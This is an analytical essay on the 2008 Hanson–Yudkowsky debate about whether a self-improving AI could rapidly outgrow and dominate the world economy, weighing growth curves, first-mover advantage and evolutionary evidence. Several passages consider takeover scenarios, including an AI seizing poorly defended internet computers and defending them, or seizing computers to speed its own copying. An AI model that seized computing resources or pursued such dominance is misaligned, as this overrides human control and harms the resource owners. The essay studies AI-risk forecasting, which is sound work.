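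The correction makes a big difference to the size of the future economy. Doubling every month for a year multiplies output by about 4,000, while doubling every 13 weeks multiplies it by 16. The correction makes little difference to the argument with Yudkowsky, because 16-fold growth in a year would still be an upheaval and would raise the same question of who owned the growth.

### The argument in premises

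In the Spectrum article Hanson mentioned the idea of a single machine improving itself unnoticed for a week and then taking over the world, but he gave no detailed argument against it. He did that in two posts on Overcoming Bias. "Singularity Inequality" appeared on 19 June 2008, and *Outside View of Singularity* followed the next day. In the second post he summed up the first in a sentence: early adopters of a new growth mode do gain an advantage, but the gains seem to have become smaller with each transition. Together with the article, the posts give this argument:

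1. World growth has gone through a few long exponential modes, each much faster than the one before.
2. The next transition will probably resemble the earlier ones, so the economy will soon afterwards double every few weeks.
3. The likeliest cause is machines that can replace human labour.
4. In the earlier transitions, the first adopters gained on everyone else, but by less each time.
5. The causes of that decline will still operate when the machines arrive.
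6. So the first project to have such machines will gain a moderate advantage at most, and an AI in a basement will not take over the world.

Hanson's conclusion depends mainly on the two claims about early adopters. If the new economy doubled every year instead of every few weeks, his growth forecast would be wrong, but he could still argue that first-mover advantage (how much the earliest adopters gain relative to everyone else) has been shrinking. If that advantage has not been shrinking, even a perfect growth forecast would not be enough to support his conclusion.

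Hanson also seems to have relied on more than the growth record. In November, in a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before. He also gave less than 1% to a single hand-coded AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful. Together, these figures imply that he put the chance of such a takeover below 4% even if the series did not continue.

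The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib in 2013, doubted that superintelligence would come at all, but he accepted Hanson's conclusion if it did. He expected it to arrive in a "gradual and decentralized manner". Hanson's forecast is decentralized but not gradual, since it has the economy doubling every few weeks.

### Fewer generations in each doubling

Hanson offered three possible explanations for a shrinking first-mover advantage. One is that the economy now doubles in fewer generations. People who find a better way of living may leave more descendants than their neighbours, and this advantage compounds each generation until the neighbours find something similar. Hanson supposed that the head start lasts a fixed fraction of a doubling time, so in a faster growth mode the leaders would have fewer generations in which to pull ahead.

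Hanson gave no numbers, so the table assumes that a human generation lasts 25 years, that a head start lasts a tenth of a doubling time, and that the leaders grow 1% more than everyone else in each generation. The doubling times in the first three rows come from the Spectrum article, and the one month for the next mode is an assumption.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Length of a generation | Generations per doubling | Leaders' gain during the head start |
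| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 25 years | 10,000 | about 21,000-fold |
| Farming | 900 years | 25 years | 36 | about 4% |
| Industry | 15 years | 25 years | 0.6 | about 0.06% |
| Next mode, human generations | 1 month | 25 years | 0.003 | almost nothing |
| Next mode, AIs copied in ten minutes | 1 month | 10 minutes | about 4,300 | about 74-fold |

The first four rows show the trend Hanson had in mind. A tiny advantage was enough for one group of foragers to replace all the others, but under industry an advantage that small hardly has time to affect the outcome.

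In the last row, if someone can copy an AI in ten minutes, a month contains thousands of generations and the leaders' advantage is large again, though still far smaller than the foragers'. Hanson conceded in general terms that this explanation is "sensitive to changes in generation times", but he didn't work out what that would mean for software.

Ten minutes may also be too short for a generation, because each copy needs a computer to run on. If every suitable computer is already in use, the number of AIs can grow only as fast as factories build more computers, and the economy might then double in only one or two generations. An AI that could rent or seize existing computers would avoid this limit for a while. If a generation instead means training a better successor, and that takes months, an economy that doubles in one month would do so in less than a generation. So the generations argument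 could favour either side, depending on what limits how fast AIs reproduce.

The fixed fraction is just as important. Suppose that a leader enters the new mode and doubles every two weeks, and that rivals take six months to copy the method. In that time the leader doubles 13 times and becomes about 8,000 times larger. In an industrial economy that doubles every 15 years, six months of growth adds only about 2%. Hanson's argument therefore holds only if imitators speed up along with everything else. They might if they can use fast machines too, but they would first have to obtain the new ones.

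Hanson's safety margin also depends on the leading project starting small. A project that begins at a millionth of the world economy would still be less than 1% of it after those six months. It would need 20 doublings, or about 40 weeks, to match the size of the world economy when the project began. The margin in this example is therefore a matter of months.

### Easier sharing and wider interdependence

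Hanson considered the other two explanations more robust. When lineages can't share information, a new insight spreads mainly because those who have it displace those who don't. A useful animal gene, for example, becomes common only as its carriers leave more descendants than others. A farmer, by contrast, can learn from a neighbour who plants seeds, and a factory owner can buy a rival's machine or hire away the engineer. As sharing gets easier, more people can benefit from an insight without belonging to the group that had it first.

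Owners may still be able to keep secrets, even though people have become much better at sharing what they want to share. A commenter under *Outside View of Singularity* argued that outsiders could usually work out how a farming or industrial technique worked, whereas a firm can keep an AI's code on its own server and sell only the results. Even robots sold to the public could run the code on tamper-proof hardware.

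Hanson had made a similar assumption in an IEEE Spectrum article. He imagined firms training a few machine minds intensively and making many copies of the best ones, and he presumed that strong security would prevent bootleg copies. He predicted "large first-mover advantages and winner-take-all effects", because investors would scan a handful of productive people and make vast numbers of copies. He thought trillions of workers might be copies of a few very docile human minds.

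This doesn't directly contradict his blog posts, because the winners in that passage are the minds that investors choose to copy, and many competing firms could own copies of the same mind. But the investors who paid for the best minds would profit too. Cheap copying combined with good security can turn a small early lead into a large one, and Hanson did not explain in the June posts why this would happen among minds but not among the projects that own them.

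His remaining explanation was interdependence. Competitors who trade with each other are harder to displace than those who don't need each other, since a firm that buys from many suppliers passes some of its gains on to them. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but, Hanson wrote, did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained more substantially relative to outsiders. He inferred that Western Europe had industrialised as a unit. As the world becomes interdependent on a larger scale, such units should grow too, and smaller groups should find it harder to displace others.

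This argument is strong as long as an AI project has to buy chips, electricity and specialised services from others, because those suppliers can raise their prices, sell to the project's rivals or refuse to deal with it. The argument gets weaker as the project learns to provide these things for itself.

### UberTool and Engelbart

In November Hanson applied the same ideas to small teams. At UberTool, his imaginary company, the tools would improve one another in a cycle, with tool A helping to improve B, B helping to improve C, and so on back to A. When the cycles are short and the help is strong, the whole set can improve very quickly for a while, which Hanson called a storm. Storms usually die out fast, and he thought that no more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

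The rarity of storms is a good reason to doubt any particular business plan. It is weaker evidence about ownership, because even a very rare storm could leave its owner dominant. A commenter under *[SEQ RERUN] A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson*, a later forum thread about these posts, gave a more specific reason why UberTool would fail. Finding the next way to raise productivity costs a small firm about as much as a large one, but the large firm can use it across a bigger business, so UberTool spends too much on productivity while it is still small. The commenter added that an AI project might do better than UberTool if it also put a lot of effort into growing.

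Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He led a skilled team that pursued this plan for many years. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse most of them had seen, along with hypertext, video conferencing and email. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but Hanson thought no one had come closer to carrying out the UberTool plan.

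Engelbart's team displaced almost nobody, and it broke up after he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson noted that the team's tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. He doubted that seeing modern software would have changed the team's outcome much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

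One failed team is weak evidence for a general rule, especially when it also ran out of money. What happened to Engelbart's inventions afterward supports Hanson more. His team understood the mouse and hypertext years before everyone else, but both became part of ordinary computing, and the rest of the world got most of the benefit. This is what Hanson's arguments about shared information and many small insights would predict. Yudkowsky did not accept the comparison between better tools for human engineers and an AI that improves its own mind.

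### What makes a winner dominant

On 16 November Hanson generalised the question. When several firms compete to make the next version of a product, such as a mobile phone or a lawnmower, how far ahead of the others will the best one be? His post "Friendliness Factors", reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, has fifteen factors:

| Factor | What it means | Effect on the winner's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
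| Resource variance | Competitors have unequal resources | Larger |
| Cumulative advantage | Winning once helps a competitor to win again | Larger |
| Grab it first | A resource costs much less to seize and defend than it is worth | Larger |
| Competitor count | Many competitors take part | Smaller over the second best, larger over the average |
| Competitor effort | Competitors work longer or spend more before the result is known | Larger |
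| Lumpy design | Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Larger |
| Interdependence | Competitors buy inputs from one another | Smaller |
| Information leaks | Competitors can learn what the best one is doing | Smaller |
| Shared standards | Similar designs make leaked information easier to use | Smaller |
| Legal barriers | Laws prevent competitors from sharing information, standards or inputs | Larger |
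| Antitrust | Society limits how much a few can win | Smaller |
| Sharing deals | Competitors own parts of one another or have common values | Mixed: they tolerate a larger lead but share more information |
| Niche density | Each competitor can adapt to a niche of its own | Smaller |
| Quality sensitivity | Demand depends strongly on quality | Larger |
| Network effects | Users want the same product as other users, whatever its quality | Larger |

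Hanson did not state the direction of the effect for a few factors, such as legal barriers and quality sensitivity, so the table gives the natural reading.

The list is more useful than the June posts for judging an AI project because it turns a historical trend into conditions someone can check. The answer for AI varies by condition. If a few deep insights are enough to build a powerful AI, the design is lumpy and the first team to have those insights may be far ahead. If it takes thousands of small improvements, rivals should stay closer together. An AI might grab computing power first. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that takes over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs.

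Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's factors and suggested more. He focused mostly on how differently the competitors are designed, how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work, and how self-improvement adds to cumulative advantage. Hanson added many of the suggestions to his list, but he wasn't sure he understood the one about output becoming input, and he didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

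In the same post he gave a reason for optimism. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals, but the successes of farmers and industrialists were much less one-sided. He attributed the change mainly to information becoming "much leakier", partly because of shared standards. This narrowed his explanation significantly, since in June he had called the trends behind both easier sharing and wider interdependence relatively robust, without choosing between them. If leaks are the main cause, the historical trend might not hold for a well-guarded AI project.

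### Why the growth curve can't establish spread

Hanson's growth model leaves out ownership, so claims about the trend in first-mover advantage need separate evidence. For example, a world economy of size 100 that doubles every month reaches 200 after one month and 400 after two, regardless of who owns the new wealth. If everybody's wealth doubles, a project that starts with 1 has 2 and then 4, which is always 1% of the world economy. If the project gets all the growth while everyone else stays at 99, it has 101 and then 301, which is about half of the world economy after one month and three-quarters after two.

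Hanson's evidence about who gained came from *Outside View of Singularity*, which compares the four transitions to animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He gave no measure of the advantage in any of them. Even if he had, there would be a 1 in 24 chance that four cases in random order ran from the largest advantage to the smallest, and a 1 in 6 chance with only the three human transitions.

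It is also unclear who should count as a first adopter. The advantage from industry was small by Hanson's account if the adopter was Britain, but more substantial if it was Western Europe. In the earlier cases, the winners were whole species or large farming populations, with no single owner or plan. When Hanson wrote in November that farmers had displaced hunters and industry had displaced farming, he was describing the success of ways of life that many separate people had adopted. None of these cases closely resembles an AI project with one owner. A takeover by such a project therefore looks unprecedented, but the cases also provide little information about how the project would fare.

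Hanson knew that growth and inequality were separate questions. In his 23 June reply to Yudkowsky, he noted that Yudkowsky had outlined a theory of growth rates but had "as yet said nothing" about what it implied for inequality during the transition.

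## June to November 2008: Yudkowsky's objection that growth curves leave out the process behind them

Yudkowsky had set out this theory of growth rates earlier the same day in "Optimization and the Singularity", which Hanson and Yudkowsky's book reprints as "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". He complained that Hanson's curves plot what life and the economy have produced but leave out whatever designed it. He argued that if the designer changes, nobody should expect the old curve to continue.

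### Designers and designs

Yudkowsky used the term "optimization process" for anything that finds rare, good designs in a large space of possibilities. In his example, randomly rearranging the parts of a car would almost never produce anything that could carry a passenger, not even a wheeled cart. He considered a process more powerful if it could find rarer designs. He counted natural selection and human intelligence as optimization processes, though only approximately, since neither has consistent goals.

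Yudkowsky measured the rarity of a design in bits. If a fraction *p* of random designs would be at least as good, finding the design takes log₂(1/*p*) bits of optimization. In a November post he wrote that chance alone would produce a forty-bit design only about once in a trillion samples (2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion). This gives "speed of search" a definite meaning in principle, but nobody can count the possible designs that are at least as good as a cat or a steam engine, and he had no series of numbers to compare with Hanson's 54 data points.

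### The protected meta level

Yudkowsky distinguished the object level, the things that get designed, from the meta level, the process that designs them. In biology before humans, cats and butterflies are on the object level, and the meta level is natural selection, a cycle of mutation, recombination and reproduction. Yudkowsky found it unsurprising that a cat is far more complicated than this cycle, because billions of years of selection went into the cat, while selection itself "just started happening one day" in a tidal pool.

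For a long time, animal brains changed little about this. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can work out how to build the other's structure, and whatever a cat learns is lost when it dies. Humans were the first animals that could design almost anything and pass on the results. They also design much faster than natural selection, which takes millions of years to produce a complex new design. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

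Yudkowsky argued that humans and natural selection have both improved almost everything except themselves. He compared the meta level, the process that does the improving, to an interpreter, the program that runs other programs on a computer. Those programs can change while the interpreter stays the same. Genes rarely change how natural selection works, and he named cells, DNA and sex as the exceptions. People have invented writing and science, which help them think, but they still have the same brain areas as the first farmers. Discovering Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, did not make its discoverer a perfect Bayesian reasoner.

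The protection was probably never as complete as this suggests. Evolvability is a lineage's ability to produce and maintain the variation that selection acts on, and Pelabon (2025) suggests that some groups of flowering plants may have more species than others partly because they are more evolvable. If so, evolution has been making small changes to its own search process all along. Yudkowsky could accept this, since his argument requires only that deliberate redesign differ greatly from such changes.

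An AI that understood its own source code could rewrite the parts of itself that do the rewriting. The machine code would stay fixed at first, and the laws of physics always would, but neither does any designing. Yudkowsky called this ability to self-rewrite a break with the entire past since the first replicator.

### Optimization in, designs out

Yudkowsky told Hanson, "You are drawing the wrong graph." Hanson had plotted output against time, while Yudkowsky wanted to plot the designs coming out of the search against the optimization power going into it. He thought time was a fair substitute for optimization power as long as the meta level was protected, because the power going in would then be roughly constant. But a self-improving AI feeds its output back into its input, which he described as folding the graph in on itself.

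He later explained the folding with the example of a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At constant speed, the labourer covers the same distance every minute. If the speed were instead proportional to the distance already covered, the distance would grow exponentially.

Yudkowsky wrote no equations for this, but a simple one makes the argument easier to check. Let *K* be the stock of good designs, *P* the optimization power going in, and *s*(*K*) the progress that a unit of power buys when the stock is *K*:

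d*K*/d*t* = *P* · *s*(*K*)

*P* is constant if the meta level is protected. If the designs themselves produce new designs, *P* rises with *K*, and in the simplest case *P* = *K*.

| As designs accumulate, further progress gets | *s*(*K*) | Growth with a fixed designer | Growth when the designs do the designing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easier | *K* | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
| Neither easier nor harder | 1 | Linear | Exponential |
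| Harder | 1/*K* | Like the square root of time | Linear |
| Exponentially harder | e^(−*K*) | Logarithmic | Still close to logarithmic |

Folding the graph speeds up growth in every row, but only the top row gives the faster-than-exponential growth that Yudkowsky expected. He chose that row because past growth was roughly exponential, and if a fixed designer produced it, progress must have been getting easier as designs accumulated.

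However, the designer was not fixed. More output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Yudkowsky himself later wrote that farming had put a hundred times as many brains to work. If human brainpower grew in proportion to output, then the past already belongs in the second row of the right-hand column. Machines that took over the thinking would then produce another exponential with a shorter doubling time, which is Hanson's forecast. I think this is the weakest point in the June post, because the conclusion depends on how constant the input was, and Yudkowsky asserted without argument that it was constant.

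People often asked Yudkowsky about the case in the bottom row, where each equal improvement takes exponentially more rewriting than the last. He answered that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on the ancestors of humans and had not needed exponentially more time for each step towards the human brain. This is some evidence against the worst case, but it comes from the evolution of brains, and software might run into difficulties of its own.

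In a November comment, Yudkowsky put his conclusion as a threshold, with a self-improving AI's curve either flat or "FOOM". The equation partly supports him. If *s*(*K*) is a power of *K*, a self-improving system keeps a constant doubling time only when the power is exactly zero. Doublings get shorter if the power is positive and longer if it is negative. Steady exponential growth therefore needs a delicate balance, but a fixed designer needs an equally delicate one to produce it, and Hanson thought he had found several long periods of such growth in the record. If he was right, some force that the equation omits was keeping growth steady.

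Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, later attempted a measurement that the 2008 argument lacked, something like Yudkowsky's graph for a single industry. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* compares the growth in research effort, measured mainly by the number of human researchers, with the resulting improvement in AI software. Software probably improved faster than the effort grew. If that continued after AI took over the research, each doubling would tend to come sooner than the last.

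The shape of the curve also affects who ends up in control. Suppose two projects share nothing and one starts 10% ahead. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader stays 10% ahead. If both grow hyperbolically, from 1.1 and 1.0, the follower is only at about 10 when the leader reaches 100, so a small lead has become a tenfold one without theft or sabotage. Leaks, trade and the other ways Hanson expected the gains to spread would have to offset this. In June, Yudkowsky wrote only that such an AI would not be bound to cooperate with a large society of equals, and called this "a separate topic".

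### Smart drugs and the one-month doubling time

Yudkowsky was willing to extend the old curve across a smaller change. He imagined a series of drugs that each raised IQ by five points. They would affect the protected level only slightly, so he could well believe that the economy's doubling time would fall to about seven years. He considered a doubling time of one month far too slow for a self-improving AI that would think millions of times faster than people and have molecular nanotechnology. It bothered him that Hanson seemed to forecast a one-month doubling time in both cases.

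Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional. An insurer can similarly estimate the average cost of the next claim without knowing whether it will be for a burst pipe or a fire. He agreed that different innovations would bring different growth rates, but he was "rather uncertain" which innovation would bring which rate.

That is a fair defence of a forecast made without knowing the cause. It applied less to Hanson's forecast than he suggested, because his IEEE Spectrum article that same month had named machines that replace human labour as the most likely cause. A forecaster who knows the cause should use that knowledge instead of the average of past cases.

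The drugs are not much of a counterexample either. Going from 15 years to seven is only about a twofold speed-up, while the transitions in Hanson's article were 60-fold and 250-fold. Hanson could say that the drugs would not start a new growth mode. But if only enormous speed-ups count as transitions, the claim that the next transition will bring an enormous speed-up is partly true by definition, and the record is weaker evidence about whether another transition is coming.

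Hanson also pointed out that neither he nor Yudkowsky had claimed a fully self-rewriting AI would be the next big innovation. If brain emulations came first, the economy might double every month for some time before such an AI existed, so Hanson's forecast could come true first and Yudkowsky's later.

### Hanson's test against history

In his reply, "Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism", Hanson derived a prediction about the past from Yudkowsky's theory. He read Yudkowsky as sorting innovations into three levels by their effect on growth. A new kind of optimization process, such as natural selection or human culture, should have caused the largest speed-ups. Improvements to an existing process, such as cells, sex, writing and science, should have caused much smaller ones, and object-level inventions smaller ones still.

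For the early history of life he used a list of five dramatic events in the fossil record:

| Event | Billions of years ago |
| --- | --- |
| First cells | 3.8 |
| Filamentous prokaryotes (chains of simple cells) | 3.5 |
| Single-celled eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 1.8 |
| Sexual eukaryotes | 1.1 |
| Metazoans (animals with many cells) | 0.6 |

Hanson counted perhaps two of the five as improvements to natural selection, and none as a new kind of process. He added that the arrival of human culture is far less noticeable in the record. He admitted that poor fossils made this a weak test. It is weaker than he allowed, because natural selection was already at work by the time cells could leave fossils, so the record cannot show how much things sped up when selection began.

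Hanson thought the later evidence was clearer. The arrival of humans, of farming and of industry had each raised the growth rate by a similar factor, whereas Yudkowsky's theory seemed to imply that the arrival of humans should stand out. But Hanson's factor for humans depends on the rough comparison with animal brains, so it is least reliable for the transition about which the theory's prediction is boldest.

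Hanson did better at explaining what caused farming and industry. He thought it more plausible that farming began because people had gradually learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place than that writing had caused it. Writing appeared at roughly the same time, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers. For the industrial revolution, he again guessed that the key was networks of specialists, which needed a large, dense economy, since scientific thinking had turned up in many times and places without starting one.

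He inferred that if changes to the meta level had not mattered that much before, an AI's mere ability to make them might not matter that much in future. An AI could have full access to its own code and still lack "anything like the wisdom" to improve it.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that Hanson was reading too much into him, and that farming had not crossed his mind when he thought about major innovations. In his sketch of how it might fit, people with language and foresight noticed that seeds grow into plants, and told their friends and children. In some regions, well-fed foragers gave way to a hundred times as many badly fed farmers, who perhaps thought slightly less well. Tax collectors took the surplus crops, which led to governments, cities and specialised professions, and people in the cities invented writing.

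This account puts farming before writing, as Hanson's does, so Yudkowsky gave up the claim that Hanson had attacked, if he ever held it. Hanson then asked why anyone should worry that a future change to the meta level would cause a speed-up if past ones had not. It was a good question, because Yudkowsky had written that after a change like sex or science "everything proceeds faster from there", which is hard to read as anything but a claim about history.

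A commenter under *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, a later forum thread on Hanson's post, defended Yudkowsky by arguing that a change to the meta level first affects how quickly people get better at inventing, and only later how much they produce. On this view, nobody should expect an immediate kink in the growth curve. The lag is plausible, since science took a long time to raise output. But if the lag can be any length, almost every speed-up will have some earlier meta-level change to explain it, and the test can no longer refute the theory.

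### Population and output as measures of search

Yudkowsky took five months to give a full answer. In "Observing Optimization", posted on 21 November, he wrote that it had never occurred to him to look for this kind of prediction. He wanted to know how fast natural selection or human thought finds new designs, and he didn't think population or output were good measures of that speed.

He gave the example of a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy. If the supply of rabbits is fixed, the new wolves replace the old ones and the number of wolves falls, by about 9% if each wolf needs 10% more food. The population curve shows a decline even though selection has produced a better hunter. Better weapons might likewise have reduced the human population or left it unchanged.

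Yudkowsky's business example supports his objection less well. He recalled that either Warren Buffett or Charles Munger disliked hearing about technical improvements in very competitive industries, because customers got all the benefit and investors got little. But cheaper goods still count towards world product, at least when economists adjust for prices, so Hanson's measure would include the improvement.

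Hanson's measure also has an advantage for the question they were debating, because an AI needs material power to take over the world, and even brilliant designs matter only once they produce some. Yudkowsky granted that knowledge turns into power "at the tail end of a very long process", which is the part Hanson was measuring.

Yudkowsky suggested that a better measure of the speed of natural selection would be how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. He wrote that he would be surprised if sex had not increased this speed. He also expected sex to raise the amount of genetic information a species can maintain against harmful mutations.

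A commenter on his post *Should you expect more speciation after the invention of sex, or less* supplied the mathematics from a textbook by David MacKay. If genes don't mix, a population gains at most about half a bit of fitness per generation. Mixing raises the gain to about the square root of the genome's size in bits. For a genome of a million bits, that is 1,000 bits per generation, or 2,000 times as fast. The largest genome a species can maintain also rises, from about 1/*m* to about 1/*m*² bits, where *m* is the chance of an error in each bit.

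Real organisms get a smaller benefit, but laboratory experiments support Yudkowsky's claim about its direction. In *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*, Cooper (2007) let some populations of *E. coli* bacteria exchange genes through a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that passes between cells. The exchange sped up adaptation, and the benefit was about three times as large at a high mutation rate, when several useful mutations were competing. One useful mutation appeared in six of the high-mutation populations, and it took longer to spread where the bacteria could not exchange genes. Yudkowsky had proposed almost exactly this measurement.

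Experiments on yeast support the same conclusion. *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a review of such experiments, describes populations without recombination in which harmful mutations spread because they were linked to helpful ones, while populations that could recombine got rid of them. *Embracing Complexity*, another review, concludes that sexual reproduction makes adaptation in yeast more efficient.

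Yudkowsky's theory did have a testable consequence, that sex speeds up evolution, and the evidence supports it, but no one in the debate had doubted it. Hanson wanted to know whether changes like the evolution of sex explain the big accelerations in history, and the fossil record is still the best evidence on that question.

### What the early fossils show

Knoll (1995), in *Proterozoic and Early Cambrian Protists*, measured how quickly species appeared and disappeared among acritarchs, microscopic fossils that come mostly from single-celled organisms, between 1.7 billion and 520 million years ago. This rate is closer to Yudkowsky's speed of search than the dates on Hanson's list are. Knoll found that it rose roughly tenfold about a billion years ago and roughly tenfold again early in the Cambrian period. Half the species that arose 900 to 800 million years ago died out within about 75 million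 years, compared with 5.4 million years for species that arose around 530 million years ago.

The earlier acceleration coincides with the spread of organisms in which sex plays a large part, and Knoll suggested that sex, or a new way of shuffling pieces of genes, might have caused it. He found no sign of genetic reorganisation at the Cambrian acceleration and credited it to ecology, since the newly evolved animals ate the microbes and disturbed their surroundings, which kept changing what it took to survive.

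This evidence partly supports and partly weakens each man's argument. A meta-level change may have caused one great acceleration, but something else caused another that was at least as large. The link with sex is also weaker than it looks from the tenfold figure, because the number of new species per existing species rose only briefly and then fell back to its old level. And a fast turnover of species doesn't prove that better designs were evolving faster.

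A similar problem affects a paper that Hanson cited for his list of events. Schopf (1995), in *Disparate Rates, Differing Fates*, divides the history of life into a very long, slow phase dominated by asexual microbes and a short, fast one dominated by sexual plants and animals. Some of the microbes, called cyanobacteria, hardly changed in appearance for more than a billion years. Schopf matched 37% of 143 thread-like fossil types to living species. His explanation for the slow pace weakens the strong support that this contrast appears to give Yudkowsky. He argued that the lack of sex could not be the only reason, and that the microbes' ability to live almost anywhere probably mattered most.

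### Slope, resources and efficiency

On the same day as "Observing Optimization", Yudkowsky posted "Life's Story Continues", in which he rejected the label of meta-level determinism. He now divided the speed of search into three quantities. The slope is how many good designs lie close to the current one. Resources are the amount of searching going on, such as the number of animals in a population or the computing power available to a program. Efficiency is how much search a given amount of resources produces, which depends on how the process works.

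Yudkowsky guessed, without doing the mathematics, that the speed of one simple kind of evolution would rise with the logarithm of population size. Going from a thousand animals to a million would then only double the speed, so even a huge gain in resources would feed back weakly into the evolutionary search.

He used these quantities to assess the events on Hanson's list. He considered sex the clearest example of a change to the meta level. Multicellular animals opened up a huge new region of designs without changing how evolution worked. Cells mostly did the same, and whether to call them a meta-level change was "a matter of taste". DNA was harder to classify, and he joked that his abstractions were already breaking down. He dismissed the filamentous prokaryotes and the single-celled eukaryotes.

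Yudkowsky concluded that an ordinary invention can have an enormous effect if it opens the way to many others, and that growth can even accelerate exponentially with no change to the meta level. Changes to the meta level are rare because evolution has no foresight. A gene that speeds up evolution over a thousand generations will vanish unless it helps its carriers within the next generation or two. A designer who plans ahead wouldn't have this limitation, so the scarcity of past improvements to the meta level is weak evidence of how many are possible. This answers part of Hanson's question about why the future should differ from the past.

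The revised theory is more believable than the version Hanson tested, but much harder to test. Yudkowsky considered counting anything that drastically reshapes the search as a meta-level change. Under that rule, large effects would follow meta-level changes by definition. Hanson accepted that meta-level innovations may be bigger than others on average, but added that an innovation's effect also depends on many other things, including how much new search space it opens up.

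### How much confidence the theory deserves

Yudkowsky also criticised Hanson's series of growth modes for describing growth without explaining its causes. The series gives the date and size of each speed-up, but it doesn't show whether farming changed the way people invent things or merely fed more inventors. Both explanations fit the same curve but have different implications for AI. The criticism is right about the fitted curves, which were all that Hanson's growth forecast used. It is less fair to Hanson, who had suggested causes, such as an economy reaching a critical size, and defended them in the June exchange.

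Hanson mainly objected to Yudkowsky's confidence. He wrote that if Yudkowsky could not connect his abstractions to the historical record, he had better have other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky replied that the need for data depended on how much weight he wanted to put on the abstractions. Forecasting the next doubling time would require a close fit to data, but answering an easy question, such as whether to expect rabbit fossils from before the Cambrian, would not. He thought it was similarly easy to say whether the curves of a self-improving AI would fall in "the narrow range that would permit a smooth soft takeoff".

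A commenter in the same thread pointed out that nobody can call the range narrow without some idea of how likely the different curves are, and said that presenting this analysis would be an excellent place to start. Yudkowsky had no such analysis. In a post of 18 November he admitted that he had never thought of his view as something that ought to give quantitative predictions. He was willing to say that things should speed up, but not that a doubling time "should be cut in half". His estimate of seven years for the smart drugs had been almost exactly that sort of prediction, made by eye. Years later, in *New report*, which announced a more technical paper on the intelligence explosion, he wrote that there had still been very little attempt to treat the idea formally.

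Hanson's complaint is much stronger against Yudkowsky's expectation of a foom than against his doubt that the economy will double every month after AI arrives. Yudkowsky can justify the doubt without data on the speed of search, because people did the inventing in the past and machines may do it in future. Hanson partly shared that doubt. To expect a foom, Yudkowsky has to know roughly how fast self-improvement gets harder as the easy gains run out. The four posts don't establish this rate, and the historical evidence is consistent with too many answers.

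Late in the comments on 21 November, Hanson said they couldn't usefully debate much more until Yudkowsky made his key argument directly, and offered to pause until Yudkowsky was ready. Yudkowsky said he preferred to go through things in order and settle each disagreement as it came up, because starting from the conclusion tempts people to rationalise. Hanson answered that at a talk he waits for the main point and challenges only what matters to it. He wrote that he would be very surprised if everything Yudkowsky had said so far turned out to matter.

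## November 2008 to 2013: the dispute over which past events resemble self-improving AI

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already been discussing method for three days when Hanson complained on 21 November that Yudkowsky had not yet made his key argument. In "The Weak Inside View", posted on 18 November, Yudkowsky explained when he thought past cases were a good guide to the future, and why he thought they would be a poor guide to self-improving AI. He and Hanson then argued about which historical events such an AI resembles, and were still arguing about this in 2013.

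### When to trust past cases

Yudkowsky thought the right way to forecast depends on how well people understand the causes and how closely the new case resembles old ones. Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket before launch because they could predict each part of the problem precisely. He called this a strong inside view. With homework essays or software projects, the causes are similar from case to case, people are too optimistic, and unforeseen trouble is common. For these cases, he agreed with Hanson that the outside view works better and that forecasters should not adjust it for reasons they think this time will be different.

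He thought self-improving AI was a new kind of thing with new underlying causes. He expected an outside view to fail because people would only argue about which past cases were similar. In his view, the best remaining method was a weak inside view, in which a forecaster pictures the causes at work and draws loose, qualitative conclusions where the arguments strongly favor one side. He admitted that, to some extent, he had come up with this scheme to justify a conclusion he had already reached.

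The scheme is sensible, but it can't settle the dispute, because Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how novel AI would be. Hanson had expected this response since June, when he wrote in *Outside View of Singularity* that people usually justify an inside view by explaining why the current case is exceptional. He reminded readers of the dotcom boom, when the old rules supposedly no longer applied. Yudkowsky wondered which method had the better record when a trend and a causal argument conflicted. That is an outside-view question, and he could not think of a historical case that would answer it.

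### Moore's law without human engineers

Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. He would not have bet against anyone who extended the trend from 2008 to 2015, but he objected to the graphs of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, which continued it past the point where $1,000 buys a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Human engineers thinking at human speed produced the trend. If minds a million times faster take over the engineering, anyone who extends the old line is assuming that the pace of progress doesn't depend on who does the work.

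Yudkowsky predicted only that progress ought to speed up. He did not assume that the new curve would be exponential, and he accepted that computing might advance rapidly to the limits of physics and then stop forever. But he said he would be "downright indignant" if superintelligent machines made slower progress than human engineers.

He likewise asked why the transitions between growth modes had happened, why they were similar to one another, and whether the same causes were still operating. Without answers, he thought, Hanson was just extrapolating a trend and hoping it would continue. He pointed out that house prices had also risen for a long time and then fallen, even without a deep change in how housing works.

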